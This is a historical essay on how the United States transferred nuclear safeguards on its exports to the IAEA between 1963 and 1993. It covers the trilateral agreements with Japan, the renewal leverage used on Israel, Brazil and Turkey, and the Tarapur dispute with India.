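Pakistan's delegate, Usmani, had described a wider gap at the 1963 conference. A country could avoid IAEA safeguards by getting its fuel or reactors elsewhere, and most of the advanced countries of Europe had done so. The United States and Britain had recently agreed to send large quantities of plutonium to France without telling the IAEA, although they applied their own safeguards. Usmani wanted the agency to record all such transfers, but the 1965 rules required reports only on material already under safeguards. The IAEA could therefore check a country's declared stock without knowing how much other nuclear material it had.

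Israel, for example, agreed in 1965 that the IAEA should take over inspections of its American-supplied fuel and the 5-megawatt reactor at Nahal Soreq. Kratzer told Congress that Israel had a second reactor, of about 20 megawatts, in the Negev desert. The American agreement did not cover it, and Israel never placed it under IAEA safeguards. A natural-uranium reactor of that size would make about 5 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran 80 per cent of the time.

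American officials at least knew about the Negev reactor. The Statute had no provision for finding secret reactors, and INFCIRC/66 did not add such a provision. If safeguarded material went missing, inspectors could ask for access to other places to account for it. But a country with its own uranium could build and fuel a secret reactor without using any safeguarded material, so its accounts of safeguarded material could balance while that reactor made plutonium.

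## How the transfer agreements worked and what rights the United States kept

Each transfer rested on a trilateral agreement between the United States, the recipient country and the IAEA. The first, with Japan, appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963), or INFCIRC/47. It left the 1958 cooperation agreement in place, including the American inspection rights in Article IX, but suspended those rights. An August 1963 amendment to the 1958 agreement, reproduced in The World and Japan Database's *Protocol Amending the Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of Japan* (1963), had changed only a paragraph on research materials.

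By June 1965 the United States had signed 13 of these agreements. Britain had signed two, with Denmark and Japan, according to Willrich's *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*.

### The terms of the 1963 agreement

In the preamble, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database, Japan and the United States make the joint request that the Statute required, but only "insofar as the Agency has appropriate provisions" for the items concerned. Because the IAEA's final rules still did not cover reactors above 100 thermal megawatts, a larger American reactor in Japan would have stayed under American inspection.

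Almost everything else in the agreement depended on an inventory that the IAEA kept. It listed the equipment and materials that the United States had sent to Japan, the plutonium that Japan made with them, and any of that plutonium that later went to the United States. A plant that Japan had built itself also counted while it held listed material. Japan promised not to use listed items to "further any military purpose", the IAEA inspected only those items, and the United States suspended its rights only over them.

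Annex B set out how the IAEA would check the items, mostly by citing paragraphs of INFCIRC/26. It covered design review, records, reports, and routine and special inspections. Later changes to the Board's rules would apply only if the parties agreed.

The agreement seems to have been stricter than INFCIRC/26, which covered only the first generation of plutonium. Plutonium made with a listed item went on the inventory, as did anything Japan then made with that plutonium. The two governments had in effect put the American principle of "pursuit" in an IAEA agreement before the Board adopted it for large reactors in 1964.

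If the Board found a breach, it would call on the government concerned to correct it. If the breach left the IAEA unable to apply safeguards to an item, the IAEA would suspend them and would no longer have to vouch for that item. If the government had put an item to military use, the Board would report the breach to the United Nations. It could also cut off assistance and ask the supplier to "call for the return" of its equipment and materials. This distinction was awkward because obstruction might be the only sign of military use that inspectors saw.

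Disputes that the parties could not settle by negotiation went to arbitration. If a dispute involved all three parties, each named one arbitrator, and those three had to choose two more unanimously. The President of the International Court of Justice could fill any places still empty after thirty days. The tribunal's decisions were binding. But a government could not use arbitration to delay the Board's findings of non-compliance, because the Board could order them to take effect at once.

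The IAEA paid its inspectors' expenses and the cost of the equipment, lodging and transport that Japan provided for them. Willrich notes that by 1965 the IAEA had borne all the costs of safeguards under every type of agreement, although its Statute allowed it to recover some of them. Board members disagreed about whether this should continue. Willrich thought the sums negligible and feared that a quarrel over them would put governments off the whole system. Because the IAEA paid, recipients had one less reason to refuse safeguards, but the inspectorate depended on a budget shared by all members, including those that had opposed safeguards.

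### One shipment of fuel

An imaginary shipment shows how these terms fitted together. Suppose that 4 tonnes of American uranium, enriched to 2.6 per cent, reached a Japanese power reactor of 45 thermal megawatts on 1 March 1964. By the measure in INFCIRC/26, the fuel counted as:

4,000 kg × 0.026² ≈ 2.7 kilograms of fully enriched uranium

This was well above the 200 grams at which safeguards began.

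1. **Notification.** Japan and the United States normally had two weeks from the fuel's arrival, until 15 March, to notify the IAEA jointly. They gave the type, form and quantity of the material, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the name of the recipient.
2. **Listing.** The IAEA then had thirty days to reply that it could not apply safeguards, for reasons that nobody had foreseen. If it did not, the fuel went on the inventory, by 14 April at the latest. Until then the American rights over the fuel still applied, so there was no gap in legal coverage.
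3. **Use in the reactor.** At the Yankee plant's rate of production, the reactor would make about 7.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA could make up to two routine visits. Japan declared the plutonium in its regular reports, and the IAEA could check the calculation. Safeguards covered the plutonium from the moment the reactor produced it, even if the report arrived months later.
4. **Return of the uranium.** After three years the spent fuel would contain about 22 kilograms of plutonium. Suppose that the AEC chose to reprocess it in the United States. The two governments notified the IAEA of the shipment. Once the United States confirmed that it had arrived, the uranium came off the inventory and safeguards on it ended.
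5. **The plutonium.** The plutonium stayed under safeguards in the United States, unless the American government substituted other nuclear material for it. If Japan took the plutonium back, IAEA inspection would resume there.

Japan needed US authorisation to send the fuel to a third country. The fuel would then leave the inventory if the IAEA continued to inspect it or it came under similar safeguards that both governments accepted.

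### The agreement of 1968

In February 1968 Japan and the United States signed a new thirty-year cooperation agreement, the text of which is in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *新日米原子力協力協定* ("New Japan–US Atomic Energy Cooperation Agreement"). The agreement allowed for up to 161,000 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 2,700 in 1958. Japan was by then building large power reactors at Tsuruga, Fukushima and Mihama and planning nine more.

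A new trilateral agreement, signed on 10 July 1968, carried over the existing inventory but changed several of the terms.

| Subject | 1963 agreement | 1968 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA rules | INFCIRC/26 | INFCIRC/66, including reprocessing and fuel plants |
| New supplies | Listed unless the IAEA objected within 30 days | Listed only once the IAEA accepted them |
| Disagreement over plutonium produced | Parties had to agree on a figure | IAEA's figure stood until they agreed |
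| Other safeguards in a third country | Acceptable to Japan and the United States | Accepted by the IAEA |
| American rights suspended | "The rights" in the safeguards article | Only rights "to apply safeguards" |
| Item the IAEA could not safeguard | No provision for removing it from the inventory | Came off the inventory automatically |
| Inventory sent to both governments | Every three months | Every twelve months |
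| Duration | Four years | As long as the cooperation agreement |

These changes allowed the IAEA to impose its own plutonium figure provisionally and to reject another inspection system in a third country. They also allowed the Board to use any of the Statute's sanctions against an uncorrected breach, whether the government had obstructed inspectors or put an item to military use. The IAEA continued to pay for inspections, and any party could still leave on six months' notice.

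The United States also secured clearer rights in 1968. The 1963 agreement had suspended all of Article IX for listed items. That article covered inspections, but it also gave the United States the right to demand supplies back after a breach, so a literal reading suspended the main American remedy too. This is very unlikely to have been the intention, because the same agreement provided for the Board to ask the supplier to call for the return of its goods. The 1968 text removed the doubt by stating that "no other rights and obligations" between the two governments would be affected.

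### Powers that stayed with the United States

Seaborg told Congress in 1965 that American policy was to transfer responsibility for "administering safeguards", according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The IAEA took over that administrative work, which included the review of designs, the records and reports, the visits to plants and the first judgement on whether a country had kept its promises, but it did not take over the supplier's decisions about its goods.

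Four of these powers appear in The World and Japan Database's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of Japan* (1958), and in altered form in its successor of 1968:

- **Consent to reprocessing.** In 1958 the choice of plant was "at the discretion of the United States Commission", meaning the AEC. From 1968 Japan could reprocess American fuel at home after "a joint determination of the Parties" that safeguards would work there. This gave Japan an equal say but left the United States with a veto.
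- **Consent to retransfer.** Japan could pass American supplies to another country only "as the United States Commission may agree". In 1968 the United States promised not to withhold consent to transfers of plutonium for commercial reasons.
- **Control of supply.** The AEC set the terms of each fuel contract. Its freedom narrowed in 1968, when it undertook to meet all the fuel needs of a list of Japanese power reactors.
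- **Suspension and return.** After an uncorrected breach, the United States could still "suspend or terminate this Agreement" and demand its supplies back.

The reprocessing veto was probably the most valuable of these powers. It let the United States prevent Japan from separating plutonium, as long as Japan kept to the agreement, whereas IAEA inspectors could report that separated plutonium was missing.

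Demanding the return of supplies was a harsher remedy, and it became harder to use as Japan built power stations. The 1968 agreement still allowed termination and return if the two governments could not agree on a role for the IAEA, but it set conditions. The governments first had to consider the economic effects. The United States had to give Japan enough notice to arrange another source of power, and had to pay for any material it took back.

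### How suspended rights could revive

The United States had suspended its inspection rights over each item only "while" the item was on the inventory. Once the item came off the inventory, these fallback rights would return without Japan's consent. If the United States had abandoned them, it would have needed a new agreement to get them back.

The United States could use its safeguards rights again if the trilateral agreement expired or if any of the three parties ended it on six months' notice. Under the 1968 terms, the rights also revived if the Board decided that the IAEA could not ensure an item was free of military use. The item then came off the inventory until the Board decided otherwise, and the IAEA could give the United States its information on the item so that American officials could exercise their rights. The 1963 terms had no such provision, although the United States could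 have argued that IAEA safeguards no longer replaced its own once the agency stopped applying them.

If the IAEA was still inspecting a Japanese reactor and the Board was satisfied, the United States could not send its own inspectors under Article IX on suspicion alone. It had to persuade the Board or give notice and wait six months. A reactor of Yankee's size would make about 50 kilograms of plutonium in that time, although IAEA inspectors would still be visiting.

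The 1963 agreement's four-year term ended at the start of November 1967, and the extension in The World and Japan Database's *Protocol Extending the Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1967) is dated 2 November. If the extension took effect only from that date, the American rights briefly revived only because it was signed late.

It was less clear whether the inspection rights would outlast the cooperation agreement that contained them. American officials maintained that the rights continued indefinitely, but in the mid-1970s the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the agreements did not specifically provide for this. Ten agreements were due to expire within five years, according to GAO's *U.S. International Nuclear Safeguards Rights*.

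Governments had known for a decade that safeguards might lapse when an agreement expired. When Israel's agreement was about to expire in April 1965, the United States obtained an assurance that Israel would keep applying its terms to American supplies. The United States also exchanged notes with Brazil about the safeguards in an agreement that had already expired. In June 1965 the IAEA's Board approved an agreement between Britain, Denmark and the IAEA, the first trilateral agreement with a clause that continued safeguards on plutonium after expiry. These precautions suggest that officials did not want to rely on the rights surviving automatically. Whether such rights survived later became a question over India's Tarapur reactors.

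Some trilateral agreements have lasted a long time. The IAEA's list of agreements involving the United States, updated in March 2026, still includes a protocol prolonging the trilateral agreement with Israel.

### The loss of inspection reports

The 1963 agreement prohibited the IAEA from passing information obtained under it to any government without the consent of the country concerned. Japan could therefore allow the United States to see an inspection report, but did not have to.

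The United States still knew a good deal from its own shipping records, the joint notifications it took part in and the inventory it received. The IAEA also had to notify it promptly of any breach. But the inventory listed what should be in Japan. The inspection reports would show how thoroughly the IAEA had checked the inventory, and what small discrepancies its inspectors had found and explained away.

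For anything more, the United States depended on its seat on the Board. The seat was secure because the Statute reserved places for the countries most advanced in atomic energy, and Willrich counts the United States among five countries that had permanent seats in practice. But the American representative was entitled to see only what the other Board members saw.

This became a serious complaint once the United States had stopped nearly all its own inspections. Fasick (1976), who directed GAO's international division, told a Senate committee that suppliers could get few details about the material they had supplied, because the IAEA did not give them its inspection reports. He said the IAEA had never disclosed a diversion, but this was not enough to assure many countries that safeguards worked. GAO suggested that the IAEA publish, for each country, how much material was under safeguards and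 how much its inspectors could not account for. That would have given suppliers some information about the quality of inspections without revealing how a particular factory worked.

GAO also criticised the government for not asking for more information. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the AEC's part in this work, replied that it had some information on how well the IAEA was inspecting and was seeking more. GAO's own evidence was limited to a few observations of inspections, and GAO acknowledged that the weaknesses it described might be isolated cases.

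The gap persisted for decades. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) reports that in 1993 American agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the country had exported, or about 7 per cent. The transfers to the IAEA were only part of the cause, since the United States also relied on Euratom's inspectors in Western Europe. The Energy Department rejected GAO's call for fuller tracking. According to the Arms Control Association, it said IAEA inspection and reporting already provided an effective system.

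Both sides had a reasonable case, because the IAEA could be checking each country's uranium properly even if the United States could not say where its own exports were. Whether this mattered depended on how far the United States trusted the IAEA, and the United States had given up much of the information it needed to decide how much trust was justified.

### Did fallback rights help?

The fallback rights could look like a sign of distrust, because the United States kept the right to resume its own inspections after arguing that international ones were more objective. Suspending US safeguards rather than ending them also left some dependence on the United States in place for governments that had preferred the IAEA to relying on one great power.

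The fallback inspection rights also offered little protection against a government determined to build a bomb. One that had expelled IAEA inspectors was unlikely to admit American ones. The United States could more usefully stop supplying fuel and demand the return of what was left, and it did not need fallback inspection rights to do either.

The rights were more useful when IAEA safeguards stopped through no fault of the recipient, which could happen if the IAEA ran out of money, its Board became deadlocked, or an agreement lapsed while officials negotiated a new one. A cooperative government could then admit American inspectors under terms it had already accepted. The rights also gave recipients less reason to leave a trilateral agreement, because American inspectors would return if a government gave six months' notice and withdrew.

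GAO considered these rights important mainly as a fallback if the IAEA's system collapsed. It objected that in 1974 the United States had agreed to supply power reactors and fuel services to Mexico and Yugoslavia, through the IAEA, without keeping any such rights. GAO's 1976 report, *Assessment of U.S. and International Controls Over the Peaceful Uses*, urged Congress to prohibit further large commitments of this kind. But the same report concluded that bringing back American inspections was "not a viable alternative" to strengthening international ones, which is consistent with its other advice if the rights were only a backup.

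In 1968 Japan accepted wording that protected more American rights than before, for up to thirty years. This is weak evidence that Japan did not find the retained rights insulting, because it was also counting on the US Atomic Energy Commission for all the enriched uranium its planned power reactors would need.

On balance, the fallback rights strengthened the arrangement, because they placed no burden on the IAEA while it was inspecting and gave the United States some protection if inspections stopped. Their value fell as the United States let its own inspection programme run down. In the mid-1970s, GAO raised the practical question of when the government could or would reinstate its rights. Reinstating them quickly would have required trained inspectors and up-to-date knowledge of the plants, and the government had less of both after the transfer.

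## Why recipient states accepted or resisted IAEA inspection, 1963–1970

By April 1965 the United States had concluded trilateral agreements with twelve countries: Argentina, Austria, Greece, Iran, Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Portugal, the Republic of China, South Africa, South Vietnam and Thailand. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that twenty partners had agreed to IAEA safeguards on American supplies. Of the other eight, five (Congo, Finland, Mexico, Pakistan and Yugoslavia) had received their supplies through the IAEA, so safeguards came automatically. Brazil, India and Israel had promised to transfer safeguards to the IAEA but had not completed the transfer.

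Senator Gore said in June that 37 countries had cooperation agreements, so about a third had transferred safeguards to the IAEA. The total soon reached thirteen, and South Korea and Spain agreed to amendments that committed them to do the same. But most of these countries had only research reactors or very small power reactors. Smyth told the committee that the real test would come over the next four or five years, when the IAEA began to inspect large power plants.

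### What governments gained

A government that transferred its inspections could usually keep buying American fuel directly, so the gains came from the change of inspector.

Foreign officials had told Sterling Cole that becoming beholden to one government was unwise in domestic politics. A trilateral agreement reduced that difficulty. Thomas, of the State Department, called it an agreement between "three equal partners", and Kratzer pointed out that the recipient promised peaceful use to the IAEA as well as to the United States. A minister could therefore defend inspection as a duty to an organisation the country belonged to.

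Japan also had a practical reason to accept IAEA inspection, because its bilateral agreements would otherwise have required it to deal with American, British and Canadian inspectors separately. It had thirteen reactors running or under construction, including a British-designed power reactor of 595 thermal megawatts, and few other recipients stood to save as much trouble. Its delegate, Uchida, said in September 1962 that Japan was negotiating transfers with both the United States and Canada, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Sixty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1962), but he did not give the separate inspections as a reason. By mid-1966 Japan had arranged for the IAEA to replace all three countries' inspectors.

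Japan also wanted a prominent place in the IAEA. It was planning a regional radioisotope centre with the agency. In 1965 it hosted the first General Conference held outside Vienna and paid the secretariat's extra costs.

Austria announced in September 1963 that it intended to negotiate a transfer. Its delegate welcomed the extension of the rules to large reactors but wanted the procedures reviewed, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1963). Austria was neutral and hosted the IAEA's headquarters, so it probably found international inspectors easier to accept than American ones. In 1965 the AEC proposed letting Austria receive uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent and make fuel for other countries. The AEC had been offering the richer uranium to any partner that asked for it, so the proposal was not necessarily a reward for the transfer.

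South Africa and Portugal may have had a different motive for accepting inspection. At the same conference, Mali's delegate called for both countries to be expelled from the IAEA's governing bodies because of apartheid and colonial rule. Accepting inspection could have helped them look like members in good standing, though this is only a guess from the timing. South Africa gave up little by accepting, since the transfer covered American supplies but not its own uranium production.

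### Objections to international inspectors

AEC staff wrote in 1965 that governments worried about inspectors from unfriendly countries and about losing trade secrets. Israel had raised the first worry, and other governments had reason to share it because the IAEA's inspectors included Soviet and Hungarian citizens. But South Vietnam and the Republic of China had signed by then, and the right to refuse an inspector seems to have been enough to reassure them.

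The staff responded to concerns about trade secrets by arguing that a company selling a reactor abroad had in effect already made public whatever an inspector could learn by looking at it. This was a fair answer for a country that had bought a standard research reactor, but less convincing for one developing its own designs. Japan raised the issue again during the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

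According to Gore, some governments objected to IAEA inspection because they saw it as a symbol of "second-class citizenship in the nuclear world". American inspection did not carry the same stigma, perhaps because it was a condition of a particular purchase. IAEA inspection seemed more like a public ranking of countries, and most nuclear powers avoided such inspection. India, for example, was at first willing to accept American inspectors at its planned Tarapur power station but not international ones.

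Some recipients were also satisfied with the Americans, who provided help as well as inspections. The United States had promised 26 countries grants towards research reactors, usually of $350,000 each. Scientists from Brookhaven advised Turkey's reactor centre on its experiments, and Argonne had begun similar work with South Korea. Transferring safeguards to the IAEA did not end this help, so satisfaction with American support was a weaker reason to refuse than it appears.

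### Renewal dates as leverage

The United States decided in 1963 to rely on persuasion, but it became more forceful when agreements expired. Most agreements for research reactors had an initial term of five years. Seaborg explained that the government would agree only to short extensions while it was trying to convince a country to accept IAEA safeguards. He said it had no reason to withhold a longer term once the country accepted.

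This threat was more serious because the AEC generally leased the uranium for research reactors rather than selling it. Brazil, for example, paid a charge of 4¾ per cent on the fuel's value, plus the cost of what it consumed. When an agreement expired, the country had to return the fuel. A government that refused a transfer could therefore lose the fuel it already had as well as future deliveries.

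The Joint Committee pressed the AEC to insist on transfers at renewal, and in 1964 six countries amended their agreements to permit them. The terms on offer in 1964 and 1965 show how the policy worked:

| Country | Short extension | Condition | Longer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 9 months, to April 1965 | Agree to a transfer | 10 years |
| Brazil | 1 year, to August 1965 | Complete a trilateral agreement | 10 years |
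| Turkey | 1 year, to June 1966 | Decide on a transfer by 31 January 1966 | None without a transfer |
| South Korea | None | Promise to request IAEA safeguards promptly | 10 years |

Turkey received the plainest warning. It had signed the first cooperation agreement under the 1954 Act, with an unusually long initial term of ten years. By early May 1965 it had asked for a one-year extension because its parliament had to consider the transfer. The United States agreed, but stated in a formal note that it would not extend the agreement again unless Turkey accepted IAEA safeguards.

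In Brazil, the operators of the São Paulo research reactor were making its fuel last while they waited to order a new core enriched to 93 per cent, which required a new agreement. Kratzer said that Brazil had given no trouble over IAEA safeguards. Its need for fuel must have made them easier to accept.

Even so, Brazil missed its deadline. It preferred to wait for the IAEA's revised rules, and American officials agreed. The Brazilian foreign ministry then decided that Brazil's Congress had to approve the new cooperation agreement, so the old one expired before the new one took effect. The United States could not make new deliveries in the meantime, but it did not demand its uranium back. Setting a renewal date thus worked better for getting a government to promise a transfer than for getting the transfer completed on time.

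Argentina is a less certain case. It signed a two-year agreement in June 1962 and had transferred its inspections to the IAEA by April 1965. The timing fits the policy, but Argentina had voted for the IAEA's rules in 1960 and may have needed little pressure.

### Israel's two reactors

The United States had already extended its 1955 agreement with Israel several times, for short periods, when Prime Minister Levi Eshkol visited President Johnson in June 1964. Johnson did not press Eshkol hard, but his aide Robert Komer did, telling the Israelis afterwards that the Americans were disappointed with their response. The next morning the Israelis agreed to ask for IAEA safeguards in return for a nine-month extension, according to Komer's report to Johnson, *Memorandum From Robert W. Komer of the National Security Council Staff*.

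A large nuclear plant was at stake, as well as fuel for the small reactor at Nahal Soreq. The United States and Israel were studying the plant, which would produce electricity and desalinate seawater. Israel also accepted IAEA observers in that study and, in principle, IAEA controls on any reactor that resulted from it.

Israel first planned to let the cooperation agreement expire in April 1965 and get its uranium through the IAEA. In December 1964 it asked instead to keep buying directly from the United States, while still accepting IAEA inspection. The Americans agreed because they cared more about who inspected the fuel than about who supplied it. When Representative Price mentioned Israeli press reports of pressure, Thomas said only that the United States had made "a very firm case".

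The United States and Israel signed the ten-year extension of their agreement on 2 April 1965. If they could not agree with the IAEA on terms for transferring safeguards, either government could end the agreement, and the United States could demand its uranium back at the current American price. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Israel* contains the terms they agreed on. Israel later obtained a larger supply of more highly enriched uranium for Nahal Soreq, according to JTA's *U.S. and Israel Sign Pact Broadening Civilian Use of Atomic Energy*.

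Israel had built the reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, outside its agreement with the United States. The US government therefore had no inspection rights there to transfer and no fuel supply to cut off, and relied on occasional visits by American scientists.

In June 1962, American officials were seeking a second visit, having failed to interest the Swedes in sending scientists. A US State Department briefing shows that they planned to raise the visit on the day they signed an extension of the cooperation agreement, but they evidently did not make the extension conditional on it. In August 1963, Kennedy thanked Eshkol for agreeing to regular visits (Kennedy 1963, *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*).

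American scientists visited Dimona in January 1964. The US State Department later warned in a memorandum that if nobody inspected the site again before November 1965, Israel would have time to produce enough nuclear material for one or two test devices. It also noted that Israel had bought 100 tons of uranium oxide from Argentina without IAEA safeguards. The purchase was several times the IAEA's 10-tonne threshold for natural uranium. Argentina let the IAEA inspect what it received from the United States, but this did not oblige Argentina to require inspection of its exports.

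Johnson wrote to Eshkol on 21 May 1965 asking him to accept nuclear safeguards, according to the list of documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. By then the United States had given Israel a ten-year extension, so it could not use an approaching renewal date to press the request. Delaying the extension would probably have made little difference, because fuel for a 5-megawatt research reactor mattered little compared with a possible nuclear weapon. In late 1966 the American ambassador, Barbour, reported that Israel seemed no closer to accepting IAEA controls, though he thought the talks were making progress.

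The IAEA took over inspection of the small research reactor but not of the larger one, which could make several kilograms of plutonium a year.

### Indonesia and Euratom

Indonesia opposed safeguards in principle. Its delegate told the IAEA conference in 1963 that rigid control would serve no purpose, especially because developing countries were unlikely to spend their limited resources on weapons. Yet Indonesia received an American inspector well in January 1965. The burden of inspection is unlikely to explain its opposition, since the IAEA would probably not have made routine visits there.

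Seaborg said that the United States would require a transfer if it renewed Indonesia's agreement. But he called Indonesia "a special case" and did not count it among the half-dozen or so other agreements he expected to deal with that year. Relations were so poor that the threat of ending nuclear cooperation gave the United States little leverage. Ending cooperation would also have risked the access that American inspectors still had. Turkey, an American ally that wanted to keep its research programme going, was much easier to influence.

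The United States did not try to use this leverage on Euratom. When Price asked whether anyone had encouraged Euratom to accept international inspection, Thomas replied only that the two sides had discussed keeping their systems compatible, as they had agreed in 1958. Euratom continued to receive American uranium, including the 93 per cent grade. U.S. Congress records show that the Joint Committee was considering proposed agreements with both Euratom and India in September 1963 but insisted on IAEA inspection only for India.

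Euratom's members had less to gain from a transfer than other countries, because they already had a joint inspectorate that freed them from relying on American inspectors and gave each member a say in how it worked. Their exemption from IAEA inspection made it harder for other countries to believe that accepting it didn't imply inferior status, since a group of wealthy American allies could inspect itself while Turkey would lose its fuel if it refused the IAEA.

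Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, wanted to keep that exemption but extend inspection in other ways. In November 1965 he proposed that a non-proliferation treaty require safeguards by the IAEA or a "similar" international system on all civilian nuclear exports. He also wanted countries to open all their civilian reactors and processing plants to inspection, including those built without foreign help. The United States could not achieve this when its agreements came up for renewal, because it had leverage only over countries that still wanted its supplies.

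## Tarapur and India's delayed transfer, 1962–1993

India wanted far more American supplies than Turkey or Brazil did, and it objected more firmly to international inspection. In 1963 it agreed in principle to transfer safeguards to the IAEA, as part of an agreement on a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. The IAEA did not take over the inspections until January 1971. India and the United States then fell out over fuel, France replaced the United States as supplier, and the agreements behind the inspections expired in 1993.

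### What each side wanted

Bombay's industry needed electricity, and the main Indian coalfields were about 800 miles away. The Indian government first planned a natural-uranium power station. At the request of an American company, it also accepted bids for reactors using enriched uranium, and the two lowest bids were American, as a State Department official told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1963. India chose General Electric, which offered two reactors with a combined electrical output of 380 megawatts. The choice left India dependent on imported enriched fuel.

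India had voted against the IAEA's first rules as discriminatory, but at Tarapur it objected more narrowly, to safeguards on equipment. NonPro Archive's *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023) summarises a British record of one conversation in which Homi Bhabha saw merit in safeguards on fissile material but questioned the need for them on hardware. Smyth, who helped negotiate the Tarapur agreement, told Congress that India thought safeguards on equipment unfair to countries that had to import it. The distinction also mattered in practice because safeguards on a reactor would extend to any Indian uranium used in it.

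The United States wanted the sale for commercial and political reasons. Tarapur would be the first nuclear power station in a developing country and an advertisement for American designs. The US government offered a loan of up to $80 million, which India had to spend entirely in the United States. Smyth also hoped that if India, a leader among developing countries, accepted IAEA safeguards on a large power station, other governments would find it harder to refuse them.

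Senator John Pastore, who then chaired the Joint Committee, thought the negotiators were conceding too much. In February 1963 he complained to Seaborg that a promise of "sympathetic consideration" for IAEA safeguards was "pussyfooting", when the United States was being asked to finance a project costing over $100 million. Seaborg replied that the negotiators were pressing the point vigorously. The clause they brought back that summer was firmer, and James Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, gave the committee some credit for it.

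### The bargain of 1963

The United States and India signed their cooperation agreement on 8 August 1963. It entered into force on 25 October for a term of thirty years. Its text is the second part of the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), or INFCIRC/154.

The United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed, up to a net 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, and India agreed to run the station only on that fuel and plutonium made from it. This exclusive arrangement let both governments keep their principles in the dispute over equipment. In Article VI India recorded, "in contrast to the position of the United States", that it accepted safeguards on the reactors only because safeguards on the fuel would cover them anyway. India's stated reason for allowing inspections of the reactors therefore depended on American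 fuel.

India guaranteed that it would not use the supplies for atomic weapons, for research on them or for "any other military purpose". The agreement defined an atomic weapon by its principal purpose and did not mention nuclear explosions for civil uses such as excavation, so a government could argue that the agreement allowed a "peaceful" explosive.

The drafters also worded the inspection provisions carefully, writing of "visits" by "personnel", whom either government could designate, and avoiding the word "inspector". The safeguards themselves were similar to those in other American agreements. They provided for design review, independent measurements and full access to the station, and required India to report every month.

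The transfer to the IAEA was to happen in stages:

1. The IAEA would adopt rules for reactors of Tarapur's size.
2. The two governments would consult on whether those rules were "generally consistent" with their own arrangements.
3. If they were, the governments would ask the IAEA for a trilateral agreement.
4. India could hold back its implementation until the station reached "reliable full-power operation", defined as a year after it had first run for a hundred hours at full power.

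If the two governments could not agree on terms, either could end the cooperation agreement after weighing the economic effects and giving the other time to adjust. The United States promised not to end it unless its other partners had widely accepted IAEA safeguards or similar provisions. Smyth said India did not want to be the only country under IAEA inspection, and he thought this fair. He had made clear to the Indians that Euratom did not count, which he called "a difficult point".

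This was a stronger commitment than Japan's of 1958, which required only consultation. In Pakistan, Dawn's *india now planning to become nuclear power* complained that only American experts would inspect the station, and reported a suspicion that India expected to persuade Washington more easily than the IAEA if it ever wanted a bomb. The complaint ignored the transfer clause, but American inspection formally lasted more than seven years.

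### Why the transfer took until 1971

At the signing ceremony in Vienna, the Indian ambassador, Vishnu Trivedi, recalled that in 1963 the IAEA had no safeguards system for power reactors of Tarapur's size, according to the IAEA's *safeguards and nuclear medicine*. That explains only the first few months of the delay, because the IAEA's Board approved rules for such reactors in February 1964.

India's right to wait explains the timing better. Tarapur began commercial operation in October 1969, so the year after its first hundred hours at full power ended in 1970 at the earliest. The Board approved the trilateral agreement on 25 February 1970, and the parties signed it on 27 January 1971. India seems to have used most of the delay it had negotiated.

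The agreement initially covered the two reactors and 598 fuel elements containing about 83 tonnes of uranium. Under Japan's agreement, the IAEA applied its own rules to inspections, but in India it took over "the rights and obligations of the United States" under the inspection paragraphs of the 1963 agreement. Its staff therefore worked under terms that India had already accepted from the Americans, including the careful wording about visits and personnel.

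India could also substitute equivalent nuclear material, as INFCIRC/66 allowed. The agreement provided no tribunal for disputes, whereas Japan's first transfer agreement had included binding arbitration.

The terms on duration, notice and the suspension of American rights followed Japan's 1968 agreement. The trilateral agreement would therefore end with the cooperation agreement, and neither text expressly kept the fuel or its plutonium under safeguards after that. Britain and Denmark had included a clause in 1965 that did this for plutonium, but the negotiators did not use it as a model.

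### The 1974 test and the American law of 1978

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without IAEA safeguards. The United States had provided heavy water for the reactor and in 1970 had warned India in writing not to use American materials in an explosive, as Senator John Glenn recounted in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). Indian officials maintained that the device was entirely Indian. By summer 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that American material might have contributed, according to Sarkar's *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (2019).

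No one traced the plutonium to Tarapur. IAEA safeguards there had nothing to detect, because the agreement covered that power station but not India's other reactors.

Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. After a two-year grace period, a country without recognised nuclear weapons could receive American fuel only if it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. India refused these "full-scope" safeguards. In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed exports, deadlocked two to two over a shipment of 7,638 kilograms of uranium. Carter authorised the shipment himself and told Congress that the United States had agreed to supply all of Tarapur's fuel, according to the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*.

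In May 1980 the commission declined to license two more shipments, totalling 39,718 kilograms, because it judged that the grace period no longer covered them. The State Department disagreed, and Carter again overrode the commission. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) explained that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement and so freed India to reprocess the fuel it already held. Continued supply would also keep the safeguards in place.

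Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the Senate hearing that this amounted to blackmail. The spent fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, which Rowen called "a kind of hostage". He added that the United States would gain little by giving in, because the agreement would expire in 1993 and the United States would then have no rights over the plutonium. Senator Abraham Ribicoff objected that India had not fully cooperated with international inspections and that other countries would ask for exemptions too.

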